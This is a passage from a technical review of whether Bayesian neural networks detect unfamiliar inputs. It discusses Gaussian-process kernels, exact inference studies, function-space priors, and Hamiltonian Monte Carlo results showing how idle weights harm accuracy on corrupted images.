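The plateau arises because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. The same group removed the plateau in a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). They reason that a finite network has finitely many bends, and that beyond the last one each sampled function is a straight line, so the spread between samples grows only in proportion to distance. They therefore add infinitely many ReLU features, spaced evenly outwards from the origin, each with a small random weight of mean zero. The sum of these features is a Gaussian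 process, a probability distribution over functions. In one dimension, its variance at distance $\delta$ from the origin is $\tau^2 \delta^3 / 3$, where $\tau^2$ sets the scale. This added variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie, and the process leaves the mean of the logit unchanged everywhere.

With this cubic term the denominator in the probit formula eventually outgrows the numerator, and the fraction shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Adding it to the earlier example, with $\tau^2 = 1$, gives these confidences:

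| $\delta$ | Single weight setting | Gaussian over the weights | With the cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 96% | 63% |
| limit | 100% | 96% | 50% |

For $C$ classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove, under the same two approximations as before, that the confidence tends to $1/C$ as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The method needs no retraining. It works because the extra features have almost no effect on the training points, so the data hardly constrain them and they keep their prior. The additional uncertainty therefore comes from an assumption about what functions may do where there are no data, not from the posterior over the network's own weights.

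The basic extension does little at moderate distances, where most unfamiliar images lie. The follow-up therefore applies the same construction to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be far from the training data even if its pixels are not. It measures a detector's false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. For the MNIST network, the rate fell from 24.8% with the last-layer Laplace method to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Also using noise images to tune the scale of the added variance lowered it to 24.2%. That tuning made the stated confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate, because one scale per layer could not give high variance to outliers and low variance to nearby training data.

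## Exact inference in small and infinitely wide networks

When a BNN fails to flag an unfamiliar image, either its approximate posterior is poor or the exact posterior would have failed as well. A better approximation helps only in the first case. In the second, it may even remove useful disagreement that came from the approximation's errors. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that a method's AUROC on a set of unfamiliar inputs does not measure how closely the method approximates the posterior until someone knows how well the exact posterior detects those inputs. They therefore studied two settings that need little or no approximation. Infinitely wide networks have a closed-form posterior for regression, and very small networks allow long runs of HMC.

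A numerical version of their thought experiment with two functions, $g$ and $h$, shows what can go wrong even when inference is exact. Suppose the functions differ by 1 at every input, the noise has variance 1 and the prior gives each function a probability of one half. Ten training points generated by $g$ typically produce odds of about $e^5 \approx 148$ to 1 in its favour. The variance between the two predictions then drops from 0.25 to about 0.007. The drop is the same at a training input and at an input a thousand units away, because in this model class data that identify the function at one input identify it at every input. For a neural network, how much the variance drops at unfamiliar inputs depends on how strongly the prior ties the function's values there to its values at the training inputs.

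### The infinite-width limit

A Gaussian process describes these ties explicitly: the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ is the prior covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. After $n$ training points with noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$U(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top \left(K + s^2 I\right)^{-1} k_*,$$

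where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and $k_*$ those between $x_*$ and each training input. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much of it the data remove. This is the linear variance formula again, written with covariances between outputs instead of weights, and the labels are still absent from it.

Neal showed in 1996 that a BNN with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. The output is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If there are $M$ units and each output weight has prior variance $\sigma_w^2 / M$, the sum consists of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The kernel is

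$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(a(x))\, h(a(x'))\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation function, $a(x)$ is the signal that a randomly drawn hidden unit receives, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the prior variance of the bias, a constant added to the output. Others later extended the result to deeper networks. The posterior converges too: *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that the exact posterior of a wide BNN approaches that of the matching Gaussian process. The formula for $U(x_*)$ therefore gives the exact predictive disagreement of an infinitely wide BNN, and the architecture affects it only through the kernel.

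The infinite-width limit counts strongly against the claim across posteriors. A network with random, fixed hidden units and a distribution over only its $M$ output weights converges to the same Gaussian process. For this network, the earlier formula $V = \eta\,(d - \gamma)$ gives $V = \sigma_w^2 (1 - \gamma / M)$, where $\gamma$, the number of directions that the data determine, cannot exceed the number of training points. With a million hidden units and a thousand training points, the data lower $V$ by at most 0.1%, wherever the points lie. Two such networks trained on quite different regions therefore have almost identical parameter variance, even though each has low predictive uncertainty on inputs where the other's is high.

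### Which priors make disagreement follow the data

The best case for the hypothesis is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2 l^2}\right),$$

where the length-scale $l$ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. The prior variance $k(x_*, x_*)$ is 1 for every input. D'Angelo and Henning rewrite the posterior variance as

$$U(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

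with coefficients $\beta_i$ that depend on the data and on $x_*$. The sum places a Gaussian bump on every training input and adds up the bumps, much as kernel density estimation does to estimate $p(x)$, the density of the inputs. The posterior variance is thus loosely a constant minus an estimate of $p(x)$. Every input starts out uncertain, and only nearby data can change that. For this prior the claim across inputs holds, and the formula explains why.

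If the training distribution never produces inputs in some region, the variance there stays high even with infinite data. D'Angelo and Henning question whether this uncertainty should be called "epistemic", since more data from the same distribution cannot reduce it.

The analogy with density estimation fails for a ReLU network because the prior variance is not constant and the kernel does not measure closeness. With one hidden layer and $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 1$, the prior variance is $1.5 + \lVert x \rVert^2 / 2d$, where $d$ is now the number of input coordinates. In one dimension, the kernel value between the inputs 0 and 2 is 1.64, which is larger than the value of 1.5 between 0 and itself.

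The effect appears in a small calculation with one-dimensional training inputs at $-2$ and $2$, a noise variance of 0.02 and an RBF length-scale of 1.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | $U$ with RBF kernel | $U$ with ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The inputs 0 and 4 are equally far from the data. The RBF kernel gives them almost the same variance, while the ReLU kernel gives 0, which lies in the gap between the training points, half the variance of 4. Conditioning on the two training points removes 76% of the prior variance at 0 under the ReLU kernel but only 4% under the RBF kernel. The ReLU kernel still ranks these five inputs sensibly, but it gives too little variance in the gap.

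The failure is easier to see with two input dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred on $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, 2)$ and treated the problem as regression. All the architectures they tried fitted the training region well, but their uncertainties elsewhere differed widely. The variance under the RBF kernel traced the clusters, but that of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network did not. The second data set consisted of two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks were not.

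The fault lies with the architecture, and a different one can repair it. If the hidden units compute a cosine, the kernel becomes

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left( e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2l^2} + e^{-2\sigma_b^2}\, e^{-\lVert x + x' \rVert^2 / 2l^2} \right) + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $l = \sqrt{d}/\sigma_w$. The first exponential is an RBF kernel with this length-scale, and the term in $x + x'$ vanishes quickly as inputs move away from the origin. In the experiment with two clusters, the cosine network's uncertainty had the same form as that of the RBF kernel.

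A network whose hidden units are Gaussian bumps with random centres also approximates the RBF kernel, provided the inputs lie well within the region where the prior places the centres. Beyond that region there are few bumps, and the uncertainty shrinks again. Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier of this type gives all classes equal probability far from the data. This seems appropriate, but the sampled networks all make nearly the same prediction there, so a detector that relies on disagreement between them would miss the input. Spreading the centres more widely moves the problem farther from the data.

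D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to check whether finite networks resemble infinitely wide ones, running five chains of 5,000 steps on networks of, for example, 5 or 100 hidden units. Even at these moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network with the same activation function. In a classification version of the two clusters, the ReLU networks sampled with HMC again agreed in regions without training data, while the cosine and RBF networks disagreed there. This result is only empirical, because the argument from density estimation does not cover classification, which has no closed-form posterior.

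The check is reassuring for small networks and two-dimensional inputs. It is less convincing for large networks, because an infinitely wide BNN's kernel is fixed before training, so the network cannot learn features from the data. MacKay called Gaussian processes "simple smoothing devices", and *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) says that the usual priors turn large BNNs into such devices and destroy their ability to learn hierarchical representations. A finite network that has learned useful features could be better or worse than its infinite counterpart at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

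Even for a fixed architecture, the prior over weights affects uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning ran HMC on the same one-dimensional regression problem with two Gaussian priors, one with variance $\sigma_w^2$ for each weight and one with that variance divided by the width of the layer. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were vastly different. Without the division, the prior variance of the output is a sum of $M$ equal terms, where $M$ is the layer width, so at a width of 100 it is a hundred times as large as with the division. The training data correct this only at the training points. Selecting a prior by its accuracy on ordinary test data therefore does not select for its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

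### From two dimensions to images

D'Angelo and Henning moved to images with SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), with each task being to tell the two digits of a pair apart. They coded the labels as $-1$ and $1$ so that they could use regression, which has an exact posterior, and trained on 1,000 images per task. They used two sets of OOD inputs, the remaining eight digits and FashionMNIST, which contains small images of clothing in the same format.

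For an infinitely wide ReLU network, D'Angelo and Henning compared the test digit that had the highest uncertainty with the item of clothing that had the lowest. The network was much more uncertain about the digit. They also searched the two-dimensional planes through such an image and two training digits for the point of lowest uncertainty, and the resulting pictures barely look like digits. They recommend this search as a test in its own right. Researchers can't collect every kind of OOD image, but they can generate inputs on which the model is certain and check whether those inputs resemble the training data.

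These are extreme cases, but on average the same network detects clothing very well. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The length-scales of the cosine networks come from the formula above, with $d = 784$ pixels.

| Prior | Length-scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Cosine network | about 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
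| RBF kernel | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Cosine network | about 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| RBF kernel | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network | about 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| ReLU network | none | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

An AUROC of 0.995 is compatible with the reversed pair, since it means that one random pair in 200 is in the wrong order. A task has about 2,000 test digits and 10,000 images of clothing, so roughly 100,000 pairs are in the wrong order.

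The kernel that looked best in two dimensions has no clear advantage in the table. The ReLU network beats every RBF kernel on clothing and equals one of them on digits, even though its uncertainty has no principled link to the input density. Brightness may explain part of this, because the prior variance of a ReLU network grows with the squared length of the input vector, and clothing fills more of the frame than a digit does. The same property would put the ReLU network at a disadvantage on unfamiliar images that are unusually dark.

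D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's mediocre result to how it measures distance. It compares images pixel by pixel, and by that measure some OOD images are closer to the training digits than some test digits are. No length-scale can separate these two groups, because a short one makes those test digits look unfamiliar and a long one makes the OOD images look familiar. In the table, longer length-scales steadily improve the detection of clothing, but beyond about 3 they slightly worsen the detection of other digits. The decline is much smaller than the variation between tasks (a standard deviation of about 0.06), so it is only weak evidence that the best prior depends on the kind of OOD input.

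Exact inference on images thus supports the claim across inputs as a statement about averages, at least for these simple data sets. The theory that explains why the claim holds in two dimensions does not explain this result. The workshop version, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), points out that practical BNNs often detect OOD inputs only marginally better than networks without epistemic uncertainty, and takes this as a sign that poor approximation cannot fully explain their limits. It also asks people who describe BNNs to practitioners to be careful about what they promise for safety.

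### Better predictions, less warning

Modellers usually choose a prior because it helps the network predict well. D'Angelo and Henning argue that this aim can conflict with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They sampled 35 noisy points from a sine wave over just under two periods and fitted two Gaussian processes. One used the RBF kernel. The other used a periodic kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2 \sin^2\!\big(\pi (x - x') / p\big)}{l^2}\right),$$

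which allows only functions that repeat with period $p$. The results, averaged over repeated runs, favour the periodic kernel on every measure:

| Measure | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss of sampled functions | 0.111 ± 0.007 | 0.094 ± 0.006 |
| Log marginal likelihood (higher is better) | −27.6 ± 0.5 | −23.5 ± 0.4 |
| Mean squared error on held-out data | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.014 ± 0.008 |

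The log marginal likelihood is the log of the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels, and modellers often use it to choose between priors.

The periodic kernel takes the same value if either input shifts by a whole period, so its posterior variance obeys $U(x + p) = U(x)$ exactly. The uncertainty a thousand periods beyond a training point is therefore as low as at the point itself. With the RBF kernel, the variance rises to its prior level soon after the data end.

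D'Angelo and Henning give a more general reason for the conflict with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on the error for new inputs from the training distribution. For a given prior and data set, the bound is tightest when

$$n \beta R + \mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$$

is smallest. Here $R$ is the average training loss of functions drawn from the posterior, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. A prior concentrated on a few suitable functions keeps the second term small. High uncertainty away from the data needs the opposite, a prior rich enough that many functions fit the data and then diverge.

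The training data cannot show whether the periodic pattern continues outside the training range. If it does, the periodic model is right to be confident there, and a detector that rejected those inputs would discard correct predictions. If the pattern stops at the edge of the training range, the model is wrong but just as confident, so its uncertainty gives no warning. The same holds for any prior that builds in how to extrapolate, including one that others fitted to the covariance of the inputs to cope with covariate shift.

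D'Angelo and Henning claim only that the two aims can conflict, and their example has a single input dimension. The image results are weak evidence either way. The priors that detect clothing best are among the less accurate, but the differences are small, and the pattern does not appear for the other digits.

### Setting the prior over functions directly

If the prior over functions decides how a BNN behaves off the data, a modeller could try to specify that prior directly. Noise contrastive priors do so with perturbed training inputs. For each training pair $(x, y)$ the method adds random noise to the input, which gives $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon$, and treats $\tilde{x}$ as unfamiliar. The training loss then includes the penalty

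$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_y^2) \,\Vert\, q(f(\tilde{x}))\big),$$

where $q(f(\tilde{x}))$ is the distribution of the sampled networks' outputs. The penalty is smallest when those outputs spread around $y$ with the large variance $\sigma_y^2$. It acts only close to the training data, and the method relies on the extra spread carrying over to inputs farther away.

Function-space variational inference is more general. Ordinary variational inference penalises an approximate posterior for straying from a prior over weights. The function-space version maximises

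$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f) \,\Vert\, p(f)\big],$$

so the penalty applies to the functions themselves. The divergence between two distributions over functions is the largest value that one can obtain by comparing them on any finite set of inputs, and no program can search all such sets. It may not even be finite. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recounts a proof that for a network with finitely many weights and a typical Gaussian-process prior it is infinite, because each assigns probability one to functions that the other rules out. One way around this uses the same architecture for prior and posterior and linearises both, which gives a finite Gaussian formula. But the function prior then comes from the network again, along with whatever that architecture assumes about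 unfamiliar inputs.

The other common way is to compare the two distributions only on a chosen set of inputs, the measurement set. Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023) did this in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, using a prior under which all vectors of class probabilities are equally likely. They applied it to single networks, dropout networks and deep ensembles, and compared each with its conventionally trained version. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, the new training left the error rate unchanged but raised the log-likelihood (the log of the probability given to the correct labels), with larger gains at larger angles.

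On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, Lin and colleagues again found a clear gain in log-likelihood, but slightly worse results on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain appeared only under strong corruption, because the same uniform prior has a stronger effect when there are more classes. The different kinds of model also behaved much more alike under the shared function prior than under their usual weight priors, as one would expect if the prior matters more than the method of inference. All these tests use familiar objects in altered form, so they do not show whether the method would reject an input that belongs to no class.

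More recent work tries to translate a Gaussian process into a prior that ordinary BNN software can use. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, derive a prior over the weights from the Mercer representation of a kernel, which writes the kernel as a sum of products of fixed functions. Their construction does not require a particular architecture. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* adjusts both the activation functions and the weight prior until a wide network with one hidden layer behaves like the target process. The software library *laplax* (2025) includes a method that adds a Gaussian-process prior to the linearised Laplace approximation, illustrated with a periodic prior that improves the predictions. In D'Angelo and Henning's example, a prior of this kind removed the warning on unfamiliar inputs, so control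 over the function prior helps detection only if the modeller uses it for that purpose.

D'Angelo and Henning object that this line of work requires someone to choose the inputs on which to enforce the prior. They give the example of the Ridgelet prior, a distribution over weights that reproduces a given Gaussian process on a bounded region. Nothing ensures the match outside that region, and OOD inputs are by definition hard to list in advance. Choosing the region to include them comes close to training on OOD data.

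Lin and colleagues' results partly answer the objection but also lend it some support. Their method beat conventional training on rotated digits even when the measurement set contained only the ordinary training images, so it does not depend on knowing the test inputs in advance. But adding training images rotated by 90 and 180 degrees improved the results further and moved the predictions on rotated digits closer to the prior. The method thus works best when the modeller knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. The Mercer construction also depends on this choice, since such an expansion is defined relative to a domain or a distribution of inputs.

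Another proposal, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), puts the prior on the true distribution of inputs and labels. It treats uncertainty about the weights as uncertainty about this distribution, because anyone who knew the distribution could compute the best weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions centred on a base distribution $F_0$ with strength $\alpha$. After $n$ examples, the posterior mean distribution gives $F_0$ a weight of $\alpha / (\alpha + n)$ and the observed data the rest, so with $\alpha = 10$ and $n = 990$, $F_0$ has a weight of 1%. The paper argues that this preserves uncertainty wherever data are missing, whereas variational BNNs often underestimate it in the gaps between clusters. But $F_0$ also encodes which inputs can occur at all, so the method presumably does little to preserve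 uncertainty at inputs $F_0$ does not cover. The user must therefore still decide which inputs to cover when choosing $F_0$.

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* instead proposes learning the prior from a collection of related tasks. This replaces the modeller's guess with evidence, but only about how functions behave on the kinds of input in those tasks.

### Is a Bayesian model more reliable than an ensemble?

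Joar Skalse and a sceptical commenter debated the same issue in a forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Skalse argued that better handling of OOD situations is a core advantage of Bayesian methods. Ordinary training keeps a single hypothesis, which can be the wrong one. In his examples, a network that should distinguish types of tank learns to distinguish night from day, and an agent that should collect coins learns to move to the right. A method that kept all plausible hypotheses might avoid such errors or at least reveal them.

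The sceptic replied that this depends on the prior. With the prior that a neural network already has, many networks in the posterior will have learned the same spurious pattern, and the posterior should be about as uncertain as an ensemble of separately trained networks. With a better prior, one could add a regulariser that approximates it and train networks in the ordinary way.

Skalse conceded that a Bayesian learner with the network's own prior should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble, and said that he was less optimistic about Bayesian methods than he had sounded. He still saw four possible advantages:

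- it might approximate the posterior with far less computation than a very large ensemble needs;
- it might make guarantees easier to prove;
- it might make it easier to condition on very unlikely events;
- its prior might be easier to interpret or change.

The sceptic thought only the last of these valuable, and doubted that it required Bayesian inference.

The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. According to a published NeurIPS 2020 review of their paper, Wilson and Izmailov regard deep ensembles as an effective approximation to the Bayesian average, even though the members are not samples from the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning's results support the sceptic's main premise, because exact inference with an unsuitable prior left ReLU networks agreeing where they had no data. Lin and colleagues did roughly what the sceptic suggested by adding a function-space penalty to deep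 ensembles, and the ensembles' uncertainty improved on rotated digits. Their result does not settle whether a full posterior under the same prior would do better, and Skalse himself said the advantages are speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

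## Long-run sampling of full-size networks

Infinitely wide networks have exact posteriors but cannot learn features, and the finite networks that D'Angelo and Henning sampled had only two-dimensional inputs. Testing the hypothesis on a practical image classifier requires a sampler that can handle hundreds of thousands of weights and assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the usual choice, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) still compares variational inference and ensembles against it as the "gold standard".

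### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is

$$E(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

Valleys in this landscape are regions of high posterior density. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum $m$, with one component per weight, from a standard Gaussian.
2. Let the ball roll for a fixed time. A computer does this in many small steps of size $\varepsilon$, each of which changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w)$, moves the weights by $\varepsilon m$, and changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w)$ again at the new position.
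3. Compare the total energy $H = E(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Move to the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise stay, and count the old weights as a sample once more.

If the simulation were perfect, it would conserve $H$ and the sampler would accept every move. Real steps have a finite size, so $H$ drifts. If it rises by 0.1, the sampler accepts the move 90% of the time, and if it rises by 3, only 5% of the time. This accept-or-reject step makes the samples converge to the true posterior in the long run. The samples form a chain, and the user discards the first part because it still depends on the starting point.

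The rolling time matters too. If the data do not constrain a weight at all and its prior is Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the weight oscillates as $w(t) = w_0 \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha m_0 \sin(t/\alpha)$. After a time of $\pi\alpha/2$, a quarter of a period, the first term is zero and the weight equals $\alpha m_0$, which is a fresh draw from the prior. The experiments below used this rolling time.

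The method is expensive because every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

### Good detection, poor accuracy

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to sample from the posteriors of two networks. One was a ResNet-20, a twenty-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The other was a CNN-LSTM, a network that processes text in sequence, trained on IMDB film reviews. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the prediction averaged over the samples was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution.

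To test OOD detection, they gave the CIFAR-10 network photographs from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object, and the house numbers of the SVHN dataset. The score was the averaged prediction's confidence in its top class, with low confidence counting as suspicious. These are the AUROCs, to two decimals:

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
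| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| SVHN | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that need only one weight setting. ODIN rescales the class scores and slightly perturbs the input, while the Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training classes. HMC did a little better than the deep ensemble, but on house numbers both did much worse than the specialised detectors. The result supports the claim across inputs only indirectly, because confidence mixes disagreement between the samples with each sample's own uncertainty.

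The same network did badly on corrupted images of familiar objects. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of intensity. People can still easily recognise the images at the strongest level of pixelation, which reduces them to coarse blocks, but the BNN classified 44% of them correctly and the MAP solution 69%.

These results are compatible. Suppose the average prediction for a pixelated image of a dog assigns 30% to cat, 25% to dog and the rest to other classes. A detector that flags low-confidence predictions will identify the image as unusual, even though the classifier will call it a cat.

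*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) argues that BNNs should be expected to classify unfamiliar images as well as flag them. It says a good measure of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" when an image is only slightly unusual and still clearly recognisable. It also notes that deep ensembles improve on the MAP solution at both tasks, so a network need not give up one for the other.

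### The follow-up experiments

To find the cause, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues turned to networks small enough to sample many times. These included a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of the image. Even at this size, a typical HMC run on the fully connected network drew 100 samples with 10,000 steps each, which required a million passes through the 60,000 MNIST training digits, compared with 100 passes for the MAP solution.

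The table gives the fully connected network's accuracy on clean and corrupted MNIST digits. Mean-field variational inference is an approximation that takes less computation than long-run sampling and fits an independent Gaussian to each weight.

| Test images | MAP | HMC | Mean-field variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
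| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Scaling | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

HMC approximates the posterior most closely of the three, and it has the lowest accuracy on every corruption except the stripe. Too few samples cannot explain the low accuracy, because using 1,200 samples instead of 100 raised it only from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightness and from 34.8% to 38.0% on the stripe.

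The convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits, failed similarly. When the test digits were corrupted with brightness or fog, a BNN with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The BNNs came closest to the other methods when the corruption shifted, rotated, sheared or rescaled the digit. When the same networks classified house numbers, the BNNs were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution.

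### A weight that training never uses

Pixels near the edge of the MNIST images are black (zero) in every training digit. A first-layer hidden unit receives the signal $z = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$, so the weight on such a pixel always multiplies zero during training and has no effect on the likelihood.

Call that weight $v$ and all the others $u$, and suppose the prior treats them as independent, $p(v, u) = p(v)\,p(u)$. No training prediction depends on $v$, so the likelihood is a function of $u$ alone. Bayes' theorem then gives

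$$p(v, u \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid u)\, p(u)\, p(v)}{p(\mathcal{D})} = p(u \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(v).$$

In Lemma 1 of their follow-up, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that the posterior of the weight $v$ equals its prior, however many training images there are. The MAP solution instead sets $v$ to the peak of the prior, which is zero for the usual Gaussian, so the pixel has no effect on the prediction.

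Suppose noise in a test image raises 25 dead pixels from 0 to 1. The weights on these pixels have no effect on a clean digit, but here they change the hidden unit's signal in each sampled network by the sum of 25 independent draws from the prior. With the experiments' prior variance of 1/100, this sum has a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each sampled network gets a different random shift in each of its 256 units, and the networks' outputs diverge as these shifts pass through the later layers.

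This is the clearest way that parameter variance produces disagreement on OOD inputs. The prior alone sets the size of the initial shift. Quadrupling the prior variance doubles the shift's standard deviation, while training on ten times as many digits with black edges would not change it. The paper proves that when dead pixels are very bright and the top score keeps a clear lead, the random weights alone determine which class a sampled network predicts, regardless of the rest of the image.

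In a model that is linear in its weights, the random shifts average to zero, so the mean prediction stays the same as the MAP solution's and only the variance grows, which serves as a warning. In a ReLU network, the shifts also change the mean, because a ReLU unit sets negative inputs to zero. Suppose a unit's signal is 0 on the clean image, and the shift is $+1$ in half of the sampled networks and $-1$ in the other half. The unit then outputs 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, whereas without the shift it would output 0. The shifts that make the networks disagree therefore also distort their average, which is why the same BNN can lose confidence quickly and classify poorly.

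### From dead pixels to linear dependencies

Dead pixels are easy to remove, but the argument covers every linear dependency in the inputs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. Neither is dead, and the data can determine the sum of their weights $w_1 + w_2$, but they say nothing about the difference. We can rewrite the signal from the two pixels as

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2).$$

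The second term is always zero in training. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, their sum and difference are also independent, so by Lemma 1 the difference keeps its prior variance of $2\alpha^2$. For a test image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the second term then has variance $\alpha^2/2$.

The general proof uses the same argument after rotating the coordinates. If all the training inputs lie in a plane or hyperplane, the coordinates can be rotated so that one axis is perpendicular to it. The coordinate along that axis is then constant across the training inputs. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances is unchanged by rotation, so the corresponding combination of weights keeps its prior. If the constant is not zero, the combination also includes the bias. For convolutional networks, the relevant inputs are the small patches that the filters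 cover.

Real images satisfy such constraints only approximately, so Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues examined directions in which the training images barely vary. In those directions, the spread of the sampled first-layer weights matched the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test digits along either the 50 directions of greatest variation or the 50 of least. The BNN and the MAP solution performed about equally well with noise along the directions of greatest variation, but only the MAP solution was very robust to noise along the directions of least variation, while the BNN was not robust to it.

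The theory also explains which corruptions do the most damage. Moving a digit sideways leaves its patches mostly unchanged, and the convolutional BNN performs well on shifted digits. Independent noise in every pixel breaks every dependency at once. A very small training set should also reduce the BNN's accuracy, because it leaves more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, the BNN scored 53.4% and the MAP solution 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both scored about 90%.

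Further evidence comes from "cold" posteriors, which raise the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1. For an idle weight, this multiplies the variance by $T$, so $T = 0.01$ cuts its standard deviation to a tenth. If idle weights cause the errors on noisy images, a cold posterior should reduce those errors, and it did. But it hurt accuracy on some other corruptions and made no significant difference on average.

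These experiments measured accuracy, and the disagreement among samples is inferred from the derivation. The derivation also implies that the mechanism is limited as a detector, because an unfamiliar photograph that obeys the same linear dependencies as the training photographs receives no random signal in the first layer. This may partly explain why HMC barely beat a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, since photographs of different objects probably have similar patches. Deeper layers can also make the samples disagree. If a hidden unit is inactive on all the training images, its outgoing weights keep their prior given the layers below, so the samples will disagree on an unfamiliar image that activates the unit. The paper leaves open how often this happens in practice.

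The dead pixel is also the best case for the claim across weights. The weights on dead pixels have the full prior variance, which identifies exactly the pixels the network has learned nothing about. But the claim fails when the dependency involves two pixels, because neither weight's own variance shows that the difference between the two weights is completely undetermined.

### A prior that removes the problem, and the warning

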